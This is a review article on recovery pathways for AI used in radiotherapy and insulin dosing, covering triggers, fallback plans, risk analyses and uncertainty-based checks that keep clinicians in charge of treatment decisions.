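# Recovery pathways for clinical planning AI: triggers, fallback plans and clinician review

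## What a treatment plan is and what a recovery pathway does

Clinical planning AI is software that drafts a patient's treatment before staff carry it out. In radiotherapy, it calculates how much radiation each part of the body will receive. Other systems plan operations or set the insulin dose that a pump delivers. Sometimes the software's output is uncertain, no plan can meet the request, or the patient's anatomy is unlike anything in the training data. A recovery pathway is a predefined route from a detected problem to a fallback, which is a simpler or better-tested action, and to a person responsible for the case.

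Most of the evidence on such pathways comes from radiotherapy. More than half of all cancer patients receive it at some point, and its plans are unusually easy to check because a plan is largely a map of doses that staff can compare with written limits.

### One patient, from scan to beam

For example, a man with prostate cancer might attend a clinic that follows the planning directive in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* by Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026). The study comes from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The man would first have a CT scan in the position he will hold during treatment. The scan shows his anatomy and gives the tissue densities that software needs to calculate the dose.

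The radiation oncologist, the physician in charge of the treatment, then draws contours on the scan to outline the tissue to treat and the organs at risk, which are the healthy tissues whose dose must stay low. For this man they include the rectum, bladder and bowel. The target, the tissue that must receive the prescribed dose, is usually larger than the tumour on the scan. *A dose-volume histogram based decision-support system for dosimetric comparison* describes the standard method, in which clinicians expand the outline of the visible tumour to include microscopic spread, then add a margin for organ motion and positioning errors. The prostate directive sets this margin at 4 mm towards the back, where the rectum lies, and 6 mm in every other direction. AI increasingly drafts the contours, and a clinician corrects and approves them.

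The physician also sets the dose goals. The directive prescribes 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) to the prostate and sets many of its organ limits at two levels, "mandatory" and "optimal". For example, the mandatory limit for the rectum is that no more than 3% of it may receive 60 Gy, and the optimal limit is 1%. Mandatory limits are hard goals, which a plan must meet, and optimal limits are soft goals, which it should meet if possible. A plan that misses a soft goal may still be the best one available, but if it misses a hard goal, someone has to decide what to do. In MD Anderson's prototype for fully automated planning, any clinical user can fill in the request, but a user with a radiation oncologist's rights has to approve it.

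Staff judge a plan partly through a few summary numbers. D95 is the dose that 95% of the target's volume meets or exceeds. D99 is the same measure for 99% of the volume, so it lies closer to the lowest dose in the target. The prostate directive uses D98 and requires it to be at least 57 Gy, which is 95% of the prescription. For healthy tissue, planners more often fix a dose and measure the volume that receives at least that much. V12Gy, for example, is the volume receiving 12 Gy or more, in cubic centimetres or as a percentage, and the rectal limit above is a cap on V60Gy. None of these numbers shows where a cold or hot spot lies, so reviewers also look at the dose slice by slice.

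Software then searches for beam settings that meet the goals. A planner gives each goal a weight, runs the optimiser, checks the result, changes the weights and runs it again. The goals conflict because the rectum sits right behind the prostate, so dose that covers the back of the target also reaches the rectum. In *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration*, Maniscalco, Park and colleagues (2026) put each optimisation cycle at 5 to 30 minutes and the full exchange between planner and physician at three to seven days. AI can now suggest the starting goals or take over the adjustments.

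The radiation oncologist reviews the finished plan, and a medical physicist checks that it has no errors and that the machine can deliver it. AI can also help at this stage by predicting what dose a good plan should achieve, which gives the reviewers a benchmark. Finally, the radiation therapists, who run the treatment machine, position the man on the couch, take a scan to line him up with the plan, and deliver the beam. In a conventional course, they use the same plan at every session.

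### Contouring models, dose predictors and planning agents

A contouring model is a neural network that labels each point of a scan with the organ it belongs to. In *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*, Chow ranks contouring as the most mature use of AI in the field. The models do well on organs with clear edges, such as the bladder and lungs, and less well on head and neck tumours, where the right outline depends on clinical judgement as well as the image.

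Average accuracy can mislead. Fu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy*, describe Medformer, a model that uses clinical text along with the scan. Its outlines of prostate tumours scored 0.81 for overlap with the physicians' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. But its boundary error, on a measure that leaves out the worst 5% of distances, averaged 9.9 mm, which is more than the whole margin in the prostate directive. Unfamiliar anatomy increases the errors. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* traces many of one product's bad liver contours to stents or drains in the bile duct. The same product missed much of the stomach when it contained barium contrast.

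Dose predictors use a patient's contours, and often the scan, to estimate the dose distribution that a good plan could reach. This takes seconds or minutes and doesn't require running the full optimisation. The prediction contains no machine settings, so clinicians cannot treat a patient with it. Planners use it as a starting point or a benchmark. Most predictors cover one disease site and one prescription, and their predictions reflect the planning habits of the clinics whose plans they were trained on.

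Planning agents operate the planning software themselves, usually through a language model, and choose each adjustment based on the last result. In GPT-Plan, an early system that Fu and colleagues review, one agent proposes optimisation settings, another runs the planning system and a third checks the dose against clinical standards, with optional human intervention.

Maniscalco and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas built a platform that links seven agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to a dose predictor and a commercial planning system. The predictor supplies the first set of goals. Then, in each of five rounds, agents analyse dose statistics and images, one agent proposes changes, and a "critic" agent can reject them, for instance if they would remove a goal for covering the target. On 60 past cases of brain, lung and prostate cancer, with no human steering, the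 platform's plans met 89.8% of the dose criteria on average, against 85.2% for the clinic's own plans. Each case took about 101 minutes and cost roughly $2 in language-model fees.

The platform started from existing contours and copied its beam arrangement from the clinical plan, so "fully autonomous" describes only the middle of the workflow. The 89.8% comes from taking the best of the five rounds for each patient. After the fifth round, the average was 86.0%, barely above the clinic's average. A clinic could also pick the best round, because the score can be calculated without a reference plan, but the comparison would still be between five attempts by the platform and one by the clinic.

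The platform's plan scored higher than the clinical plan in 35 cases, the same in 13 and lower in 12. All 12 lower scores were for arc treatments, in which the machine rotates around the patient with the beam on, rather than fixed-beam treatments. Maniscalco and colleagues suggest this happened because the planning system let the agents change goals only between optimisation runs, and arc optimisation commits to beam shapes early in each run.

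The 12 matter more than the 35 for anyone building a recovery pathway. The score counts every criterion equally, regardless of how much harm missing it might cause. The paper calls the cases "relatively standard", and each ran for exactly five rounds, so the study didn't test whether the platform can recognise when a plan is finished, which other planning agents can fail to do. It therefore doesn't show how the platform would handle a directive that no plan can satisfy, or a patient for whom the dose predictor works poorly.

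The platform has one small fallback of its own for finding a plan's goals. It looks first for the physician's directive for that patient, then for a standard sheet for the disease site, then for the institution's broadest safety limits. That order is sensible, but a reviewer needs to know which source supplied the goals, because a plan can meet every general safety limit and still miss what the physician wanted for this patient.

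### Re-planning with the patient on the couch

Online adaptive radiotherapy fits most of this workflow into a single visit. Staff scan the patient at the start of the session, AI contours the anatomy on that scan, and the software produces two plans. The scheduled plan is the reference plan, approved before the course began and recalculated on the new anatomy. The adapted plan is newly optimised for that anatomy with the same clinical goals. Staff usually choose the adapted plan.

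Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues timed 744 online adaptive radiotherapy sessions for 30 patients with cervical cancer in Amsterdam (*Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer*, 2026). The median session lasted 33 minutes.

| Step | What happens | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Therapists position the patient and take the first scan | 5.0 |
| 2 | AI contours the organs | 1.4 |
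| 3 | Staff review and correct the organ and target contours | 10.0 |
| 4 | Software generates the scheduled and adapted plans | 2.6 |
| 5 | Staff review the plans, choose one and run an independent dose check | 3.7 |
| 6 | A second scan confirms that the target is still in place | 1.8 |
| 7 | The machine delivers the beam | 2.7 |
| 8 | A third scan shows whether the target stayed in place | 3.4 |

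The AI step takes less than 90 seconds, and checking its output takes ten minutes. Review time correlated more strongly with total session time than the time spent on any other step did. Staff corrected the AI contours for all 30 patients.

Staff have to work quickly because the anatomy keeps changing. The bladder fills and gas moves through the bowel, but the plan fits the body as it was at the first scan. In 60 of the 744 sessions (8.1%), the second scan showed part of the uterus outside the target's margin before the beam started. Staff then adjusted the patient's alignment, had the patient empty the bladder or released gas from the rectum. In five sessions, the uterus and cervix had moved so far that staff began again. After a corrective action, part of the uterus was outside the margin on the final scan in 27 of 57 sessions, so a fallback needs its own check.

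More careful review therefore has a drawback, because each extra minute makes the first scan a little more out of date. *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Shirai, Kishi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual window for the adaptive steps as 15 to 30 minutes. A planner who gets stuck on an ordinary case can ask a colleague the next day, but a planner who gets stuck during an adaptive session needs help while the patient lies still.

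Clinics staff this differently. In Amsterdam, therapists lead after five supervised sessions per patient, with a physician and a physicist on call. *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) describes a German hospital where a therapist starts the AI contouring and calls the responsible physician to the console by radio at each session. The median session there lasted 23 minutes after the clinic automated one slow contour and installed faster imaging. If a recovery pathway ends with "call the physician", the Amsterdam therapists have to bring in the on-call physician, while the German therapists have already called theirs as part of the normal session.

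### Triggers, fallbacks and silent failures

The Amsterdam sessions already include a small recovery pathway. The trigger is a second scan that shows the uterus outside the margin. A trigger is a measurable condition that stops the normal process and starts a fallback, which here is having the patient empty the bladder and scanning again. The therapist leading the session is responsible, with on-call staff as backup.

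A recovery pathway is a procedure that staff agreed on beforehand. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which concerns health apps that decide when to prompt their users, defines fallback methods as procedures specified before deployment and run when an issue occurs. It also describes two limits that apply to radiotherapy. Sometimes no suitable fallback is apparent, and sometimes the problem is discovered too late for one to help.

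The second limit leads to silent failure, a wrong output with no sign of error. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes the typical form as a confident but incorrect output that clinicians may act on unknowingly. This can happen even when the model is not at fault. In a prostate study, Court and colleagues deliberately entered a 3 mm margin all round for four patients, instead of the directive's 4 and 6 mm. The automated system followed the instruction and produced plans that met their dose goals on the wrong target. When the dose was measured on the correct target, the median D98 for the prostate fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

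Five physicists then reviewed the plans. Two never commented on margins and missed every error. The other three caught them all, but their warnings were of little use because they also flagged many correct plans. They passed only 13% to 63% of the plans whose margins were right. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the structure's name made no difference. Five reviewers from one hospital is a small sample, but it is enough to show that physicist review is a weak trigger for this kind of error.

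Graceful degradation is the opposite of failing silently. The system loses function in planned steps and remains safe at each one. Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, argues that a system performing poorly should default to a mode that keeps humans in control rather than continue producing misleading output. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing, but the principle is hard to dispute. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, makes the principle more exact by requiring the reduced mode to have an explicit boundary, so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation at lower quality. For example, if a clinic's contouring model fails around bile-duct stents, the clinic could still use it for the kidneys in patients with stents and draw the liver by hand, provided that the rule is written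 down and the software enforces it.

The robotics paper also warns that stopping immediately can be unsafe, as when a robot is supporting a person. The problem is milder in radiotherapy. Sending one patient home untreated for a day may be right, but a pathway that frequently does this delays treatment, which reduces tumour control.

According to *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis*, a diagnostic agent might respond to a broken tool by retrying a limited number of times, switching to a validated alternative, marking the result as partial, or abstaining and passing the case to a human. Treatment planning has three main options. Rollback returns to an earlier approved plan, whose strengths and weaknesses staff already know. When goals conflict, the system can instead offer the clinician a choice of several plans with different trade-offs, ideally Pareto-optimal ones, in which no goal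 can improve without another getting worse. Escalation stops the process and passes the case, with the reason for stopping, to a named human role.

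## Matching each failure to a fallback

A team builds a recovery pathway by listing possible failures, then giving each one a trigger, a fallback and a person who decides. Radiotherapy departments already list possible failures before they introduce a new technique. Most use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which scores failures one by one. Some use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe actions where people and software interact.

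### Scoring failures one at a time

In an FMEA, physicians, physicists and therapists map the workflow and ask how each step could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Occurrence is how often they expect the failure, and severity is how much harm it would do if nobody caught it. Detectability is how likely staff are to miss it, so a 10 means they almost certainly would. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number. For example, if a team scores the use of the wrong template for a plan's dose goals as 4 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 5 for detectability, the risk priority number is 4 × 8 × 5 = 160.

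Each department decides how to interpret such a score. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* (Wilke, Christ and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale at University Hospital Zurich, where a score below 125 means low risk and a score above 250 means high risk that staff must reduce. The template failure would score between the two, so staff should reduce the risk if they can.

The Zurich team also turned a risk into a working trigger. An automated check compares the day's target with the earlier one, and if the volume has changed by more than 20%, the physicist and the physician have to explain the change. The rule names the people responsible but leaves the fallback to their discussion. Many entries in published risk analyses also specify no fallback, because the analyses are meant to prevent or catch failures.

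The multiplied score also doesn't show the individual ratings behind it. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario gave to 63 possible failures in conventional radiotherapy. Choosing the wrong version of a plan, with a large effect on the dose, scored 72. A collision between parts of the treatment machine, such as an imaging arm and the couch, also scored 72, but its severity was below 8, while the wrong plan's was 9. Teams commonly address this by flagging every failure with a severity of 8 or more, whatever its multiplied score.

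Rangel and colleagues tested an alternative from the car industry, a lookup table called "action priority" that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. It flagged 7 of the 63 failures, compared with 30 for the traditional method, and the failures it dropped included the wrong plan version. A short list helps a department decide what to prevent first, but a recovery pathway also has to cover rare failures because staff will need instructions when one happens.

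The physicists disagreed more about detectability than about the other two scores, even after discussing it. Detectability matters most here because a failure that nobody notices can't start a fallback, so this disagreement is a problem. Rangel and colleagues describe action priority as less sensitive to such disagreements, but when they replaced the average scores with the highest that anyone had given, the action priority list grew from 8 failures to 38. The traditional list grew only from 24 to 30, partly because it always includes about the top quarter.

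### What clinics have found

*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies from eight institutions in Germany, Switzerland, the United States and Japan. The studies yielded 300 failure modes, of which 49.6% counted as high-risk. Human and process factors appeared in 144 entries, such as loading the wrong patient's plan, overlooking a bad automatic contour or making a poor decision under time pressure. Contouring appeared in 124, data quality in 35 and changes in anatomy in 15, with some entries in more than one group.

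The 49.6% describes what teams listed, not how often treatments go wrong. Each institution set its own definition of high risk, and centres with little experience of the technique tended to use the label more readily. The Zurich analysis is one of the 11, and by its own thresholds none of its 23 failure modes was high-risk. The studies also counted different things. A team in Rochester recorded only failures that had happened, in over 1,000 sessions, while others included hypothetical ones.

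University Hospital Würzburg in Germany is the most useful case because its staff both predicted failures and recorded those that occurred. They listed 122 failure modes in 2022, before they began treating patients on the Ethos, a machine for online adaptive radiotherapy. They then logged every irregularity for a year, during which they delivered 400 adaptive sessions. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, report 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatments. Routine checks caught most of these before they could do harm. The team merged overlapping entries in its original list, added new ones and ended with 111 failure modes.

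The original list included many of the problems, but not all. In one case, the target barely fit within the machine's field when staff made the reference plan. During the session the patient shifted or the target lengthened, and the adapted plan no longer covered it. The machine could not add a second isocentre, the point around which it aims its beams, because the reference plan had only one. In another case, a few unintended clicks froze a structure that should have been recalculated from the day's contours, so it kept its old shape.

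Some safeguards created risks of their own. The Ethos did not report delivered doses to the hospital's main record system, so staff had to enter each session by hand, and they forgot at least 27 times in the year. Sometimes someone also "corrected" the record by entering a session the patient had missed, an error that Wegener and colleagues call especially difficult to detect. Either mistake could lead to the wrong number of treatments. The two errors ranked second and sixth among the 111, with scores of 95.2 and 66.3, and neither had been on the original list.

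The top-ranked failure, with a score of 102.4, was the unexpected absence of the physician who knew the patient. A colleague trained on the machine then had to take over without knowing the details of that patient's contours. The team estimated that structured notes on contouring would cut the score to 61.1. A pathway that names a role therefore also needs a deputy who has those notes.

The re-analysis took about 100 hours of staff time in meetings and scoring, and roughly another 100 in preparation. That is a lot for a small department, but the year's log provided information that earlier discussion could not have.

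### Looking for unsafe actions

STPA starts from the observation that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. A team draws the people and software as a network in which each gives instructions and receives feedback. For each instruction, called a control action, the team asks what happens if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it incorrectly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.

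The second scan, which staff take just before the beam starts, can fail in several ways. Staff might skip it, as Würzburg's staff did three times in the first year, match it to the wrong structure, or take it so early that the patient's bladder fills further before treatment. Each failure needs a different trigger. A software lock can stop treatment when the scan is missing, but it can't detect whether staff matched the scan properly.

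In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) applied the method at Massachusetts General Hospital, where an Ethos machine had to exchange data with another company's record system. They found 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. Existing checks would have caught 257 of the 496, and the team looked for new safeguards for the other 239.

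The most common causes were distraction or omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). Delay or stress on the workflow made up 61.3% of the hazards, and incorrectly delivered radiation made up 35.8%. A delay can lead to a dose error when a patient is on the couch, though in most other settings it would be minor.

STPA gives no scores, so a team needs some way to rank hundreds of entries. Foote and colleagues ranked their entries by whether current checks would catch them. The list also depends on who makes it, and theirs came mainly from physicists. In over 600 treatment sessions, staff saw no unsafe action that was missing from the list. This is encouraging, but the analysis continued through the first year of treatments, so the team could add what it learned. The team also could not measure whether the new safeguards reduced errors.

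An FMEA is better at ranking known failures, and STPA is better at finding bad handovers in a system that nobody has used yet. STPA therefore seems a good first choice for a new planning agent, which issues instructions to other software. A department with a year of incident records can get more from updating its FMEA.

### Why the cause decides the fallback

An adapted plan might give too little dose to part of the target because the AI drew the target too large, because the target moved beyond the machine's field, or because the bowel lies so close that no plan can treat the whole target and still spare the bowel. The dose figures could look much the same in all three cases.

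If the contour is wrong, generating alternative plans doesn't help, because the optimiser bases each one on the same wrong contour. The scheduled plan's beams were set before the error, but that plan is also hard to judge because the software measures its coverage on the day's wrong contour. Staff have to correct the contour and recalculate before they compare any plans. If the contours are right but the goals conflict, the plans are valid and recalculating only uses up time, so the radiation oncologist has to choose one.

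The same tissue density error can have different causes on different machines. Balaji and colleagues found that on ViewRay machines, which use MRI, it usually happens because someone forgets or misapplies a manual correction, so a checklist and a second reader help. On older Ethos machines, the cause is more often gas or a large change in anatomy that distorts the software's density map. On the Elekta Unity, the densities come from the reference scan, so a mistake made there recurs at every later session with no sign of error. Rolling back to the reference plan would reintroduce the mistake.

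A clinic could start from the eight entries below. Published risk analyses and treatment logs describe these failures or close variants of them. The fallback paired with each failure is a suggestion, and each clinic has to check it against its own machine, margins and staffing. The numerical limits come from Zurich.

| Failure | Trigger | First fallback | If that fails | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
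| AI draws the target wrongly | Reviewer rejects the outline, or its volume has changed by more than 20% | Copy the target from the reference plan, correct it by hand and recalculate both plans | Postpone the session | Radiation oncologist |
| A margin structure no longer updates with the target | Automated check finds the wrong distance between the two | Rebuild the structure and re-optimise | Scheduled plan, if its margins cover the day's anatomy | Medical physicist |
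| The density map is wrong | Recalculating with the body set to water changes the mean target dose by an amount outside −1% to +4% | Correct the densities, or release gas and rescan | Postpone the session | Medical physicist |
| Bladder or bowel filling moves the target | Second scan shows the target outside its margin | Empty the bladder or release gas, then rescan | Begin again with a new plan, or postpone | Lead therapist, then radiation oncologist |
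| Software produces no adapted plan | Error message, or a time limit passes | Retry once, then use the scheduled plan if its margins are wide enough | Postpone the session | Radiation oncologist |
| Target extends beyond the machine's field | Automated length check | Reposition the patient and rescan | Make a new reference plan with two isocentres | Medical physicist |
| Contours are right but goals conflict | Adapted plan misses a hard goal | Compare the adapted, scheduled and any alternative plans | Revise the goals and record why, or postpone | Radiation oncologist |
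| Machine or server is down | Outage passes a set limit | Use an approved plan on another machine | Postpone and correct the session count | Medical physicist |

In the first year, Würzburg's staff noted 24 times that the software's suggested target was inadequate and that carrying over the old target outline worked better. A conflict between goals is the only failure that calls for a choice of plans as the first response.

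How well the scheduled plan works as a fallback depends on the clinic's margins. When Würzburg's machine occasionally failed to calculate an adapted plan, staff could return to the initial one. Wegener and colleagues warn that doing so may compromise the treatment if the clinic has reduced its margins because it expected to adapt every day. Smaller margins are one of the main benefits of adaptation, so a clinic that takes full advantage of them also weakens its simplest fallback.

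Keeping several plans ready also creates a risk of using the wrong one. The high-risk failures that Balaji and colleagues collected include delivering the old plan instead of the optimised one and confusing two variants of a plan. The screen should therefore show which plan is active, and staff should confirm it again after any switch.

### When to switch, retry and stop

Control engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades: how to use a controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe. Their standard answer is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a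 system was running.

The safe controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one does, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. The safe controller has to keep the system out of danger, and it can be slow or crude as long as engineers can verify it. A second copy of the complex controller would be a poor substitute because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, copies remain vulnerable to the same design faults, which are common in learned components. A clinic has this problem if it backs up one contouring model with another trained on the same scans.

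The hard part is timing the switch so that the safe controller can still recover the situation. Engineers call the set of situations it can recover the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that sound switching logic depends on how well they have described this region. The system falls back unnecessarily if they draw the region too small, and too late if they draw it too large.

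In adaptive radiotherapy, the AI contours and adapted plan correspond to the complex controller, and the scheduled plan corresponds to the safe one. The scheduled plan's recoverable region is roughly the range of anatomy that its margins cover. The comparison is useful, but radiotherapy's safeguards are weaker. Engineers can sometimes prove that a safe controller will work anywhere in its region, whereas a physician approved the reference plan on one day's anatomy. Monitoring also depends partly on people, who can miss errors, as some physicists did in the Houston margin study.

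Still, the design suggests an order for the steps. Staff should first fix the cause of the failure if they know it and have time, because that preserves the benefit of adapting. If they can't, they should use the scheduled plan if the anatomy is within its margins. If it isn't, the radiation oncologist decides whether any available plan is acceptable, with postponement as the last resort.

A retry makes sense only if something has changed or the fault was temporary, such as a dropped connection. Running the same optimiser on the same contours and goals will probably fail in the same way. Time also limits retries. At the median speeds recorded in Amsterdam, repeating the contouring, review and planning would take about 14 minutes, which is nearly all of a 15-minute adaptive window and almost half of a 30-minute one. One software retry and one repeat of the contouring are therefore a reasonable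 maximum for most sessions. The pathway should state this limit so that tired staff don't have to negotiate it beside the patient.

A clinic also needs rules for going back to automation. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. If the limits for leaving and returning to automation are identical, a borderline case can switch repeatedly between automation and the fallback, so the limit for returning should be stricter. For a planning system, one good output is weak evidence of recovery. If a model has failed on patients with a particular implant, staff should find the cause and test the repair on similar cases before using the model on such patients again.

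A fallback can also fail, as corrective actions in Amsterdam often did, so each one needs its own trigger. The last fallback should depend on as little as possible. In some Simplex variants, if the software can't verify a new command within a time limit, the system follows a stored safe one. The radiotherapy equivalent is to leave the beam off unless somebody has approved a plan for that session, which works even when the planning software and the network are both down.

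### How insulin pumps hand back control

Data on fallbacks are available from tens of thousands of insulin pump users, but radiotherapy has no data on that scale. In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts the insulin dose every few minutes. When the algorithm can't continue, the pump returns to manual mode, where it delivers insulin at a preset background rate and the user makes any corrections. Switching off altogether would be dangerous because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time.

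The MiniMed 670G, the first such system regulators approved, degrades in steps. According to *Exiting Auto Mode*, a page from its manufacturer, Medtronic, the pump can spend up to 90 minutes in an intermediate state called Safe Basal, then leaves automatic mode if the problem persists. Certain alarms, including one for blocked insulin flow, also end automatic mode and require the user to act. That distinction is sensible because a more cautious dose can't help if no insulin is getting through.

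Other triggers depend on the algorithm's own behaviour. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial of two insulins in 670G users, reports counts that add up to 1,194 exits from automatic mode. About 30% followed high glucose, defined as more than 300 mg/dL for one hour or 250 mg/dL for three. Another 28% came after the algorithm had stayed at its highest or lowest permitted dose for too long, a sign that its model of the user might be wrong. Users caused 15% by switching automatic mode off or suspending the pump. The remaining 27% had no identified cause, and a hospital with that many unexplained fallbacks would find it harder to learn from them.

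Exits were frequent on this system. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reported 8.4 a week over the first two weeks, after which the rate fell to 4.2 and stayed there. Medtronic changed the conditions for exits in the system's successor, the 780G, to reduce the burden on users. Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, found 0.9 exits a week (0.4 started by the system and 0.5 by users) among 4,120 users, who spent 94.1% of their time in automatic mode. Cordero, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G*, found about 0.1 exits a day among 36,303 users of a newer sensor that needs no calibration.

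The average results suggest that the 780G did not achieve fewer exits by carrying on when it should have stopped. Its users spent 2.5% of their time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, against 2.4% in an earlier group on the 670G, and 76.2% of their time in the target range, against 72.0%. But these were different groups of people, and the 780G also doses differently. Da Silva and colleagues, several of whom worked for Medtronic, had no data on severe low-glucose episodes or on people who had stopped using the pump, so the comparison could miss rare dangerous failures.

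Many exits had little to do with difficult glucose control. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports 1.2 exits per person per week, of which missed calibrations caused 0.3 and expired sensors 0.2. About a quarter of exits happened overnight, when the person who must take the next step is likely to be asleep.

Some users respond to such demands by giving up automation. *Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, cites one study in which 33% of 670G users had stopped using it within 12 months and another in which 30% of children had stopped within six. The main reasons included sensor errors, too many alarms and the work of calibration. Other users keep the device but ignore its alarms. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* cites a survey in which about 25% of parents and caregivers admitted to not responding to repeated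 glucose alarms. A trigger that fires too often can therefore prevent the recovery pathway from working, because users ignore the alarm or stop using the automation.

Manual mode has its own weaknesses. Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, note that the preset rate often stays unchanged for months between clinic visits, although the user's needs may change, especially in childhood. The pump can then fall back to a dose that is too high or too low. People also lose the habit of managing without automation. In *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, a 2026 interview study, health staff advised users to switch to manual mode while the pump adapted to a more active routine, but users accustomed to automatic mode could find this hard.

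## Setting triggers for uncertain predictions and unfamiliar anatomy

An insulin pump can leave automatic mode when it measures high glucose, but radiotherapy has few direct measurements of an AI model's mistakes. When a contouring model outlines a new patient's prostate, no correct outline exists yet to compare it with, so a trigger has to rely on indirect evidence. Software can measure how much the output varies when it repeats the calculation in slightly different ways, and how much the scan or the anatomy differs from the training data. A clinic needs both checks, because a model can give consistent, confident answers about a patient unlike any in its training data.

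### From a prediction to an uncertainty score

A contouring model gives each voxel, or small block of the scan, a probability of belonging to a structure. Software then draws the outline around the voxels above 50%, and a voxel at 51% looks the same as one at 99%. Predictive entropy recovers the difference. If p is the probability that a voxel belongs to the target, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

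The score is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0.08 when p is 0.99.

Neural networks tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, so researchers usually collect several predictions and average them before calculating the entropy. A deep ensemble gets them from several networks of the same design, each trained separately. A checkpoint ensemble takes less computation to train because it uses copies of one network saved at different points in a single training run. Monte Carlo dropout also needs only one network, but switches off a random selection of its internal units on each pass, so 50 passes give 50 slightly different predictions. Test-time augmentation keeps the network the same and changes the scan, for instance by rotating it a few degrees or making it brighter, then maps each prediction back to the scan's original position.

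*Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification in Radiotherapy Applications*, by Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues, reviews 56 studies of methods for estimating AI uncertainty, published up to January 2024. Half dealt with contouring. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method (32%), followed by ensembles (16%).

Entropy alone can't distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. Suppose two networks both give a voxel a probability of 0.5. Their average is 0.5, and its entropy is 1 bit. If one network gives 0 and the other gives 1, the average and its entropy are the same, even though the networks disagree. Mutual information distinguishes these cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average. It is 0 bits when both networks give 0.5, and 1 bit when one gives 0 and the other gives 1.

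The choice of fallback depends on the source of the uncertainty. If an organ's border is blurred in the scan, more training data won't sharpen it, so a clinician has to judge where the edge lies. Strong disagreement between networks suggests that the training data contained too few similar patients, in which case staff should be wary of the whole contour.

Dose predictors output a dose in gray, so their usual uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the predictions at each voxel.

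### Where uncertainty scores find errors

Patients who receive total marrow and lymph node irradiation have a whole-body scan with hundreds of slices. The target extends through most of them, and nobody has time to check every slice closely. Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, asked which uncertainty method would best direct a reviewer who can look at only a small part of the scan. They had data from 45 patients at one hospital and trained networks to outline the lymph nodes and spleen. For each of 20 test patients, they highlighted the most uncertain voxels and measured how much of the network's error lay among them.

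The table gives the share of missed target tissue that fell inside the highlighted region, for different review budgets.

| Method | 0.5% of voxels | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.7% | 71.8% | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 71.5% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 71.6% | 88.1% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Checkpoint ensemble with temperature scaling and test-time augmentation | 75.8% | 92.2% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

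With the single network, more than a quarter of the missed tissue stayed outside the highlighted region even at the largest budget. Training five networks barely helped, but temperature scaling solved most of the problem without retraining. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant, here 3, before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme without moving the outline.

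For a single network, temperature scaling also shouldn't change which of two voxels is more uncertain. The improvement therefore probably comes from voxels whose probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the software rounded their entropy to zero, leaving them tied until scaling restored their order. Brioso and colleagues saw many such ties in one patient, for whom the deep ensemble gave fewer than 1% of voxels a nonzero uncertainty. A clinic buying a contouring product should ask how the vendor calibrated its probabilities before paying for an ensemble.

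A large budget catches nearly every error, but most of the voxels it highlights are correct. At 5%, the overlap scores imply that only about one highlighted voxel in 30 was wrong. The study also didn't measure whether the maps helped clinicians correct contours faster.

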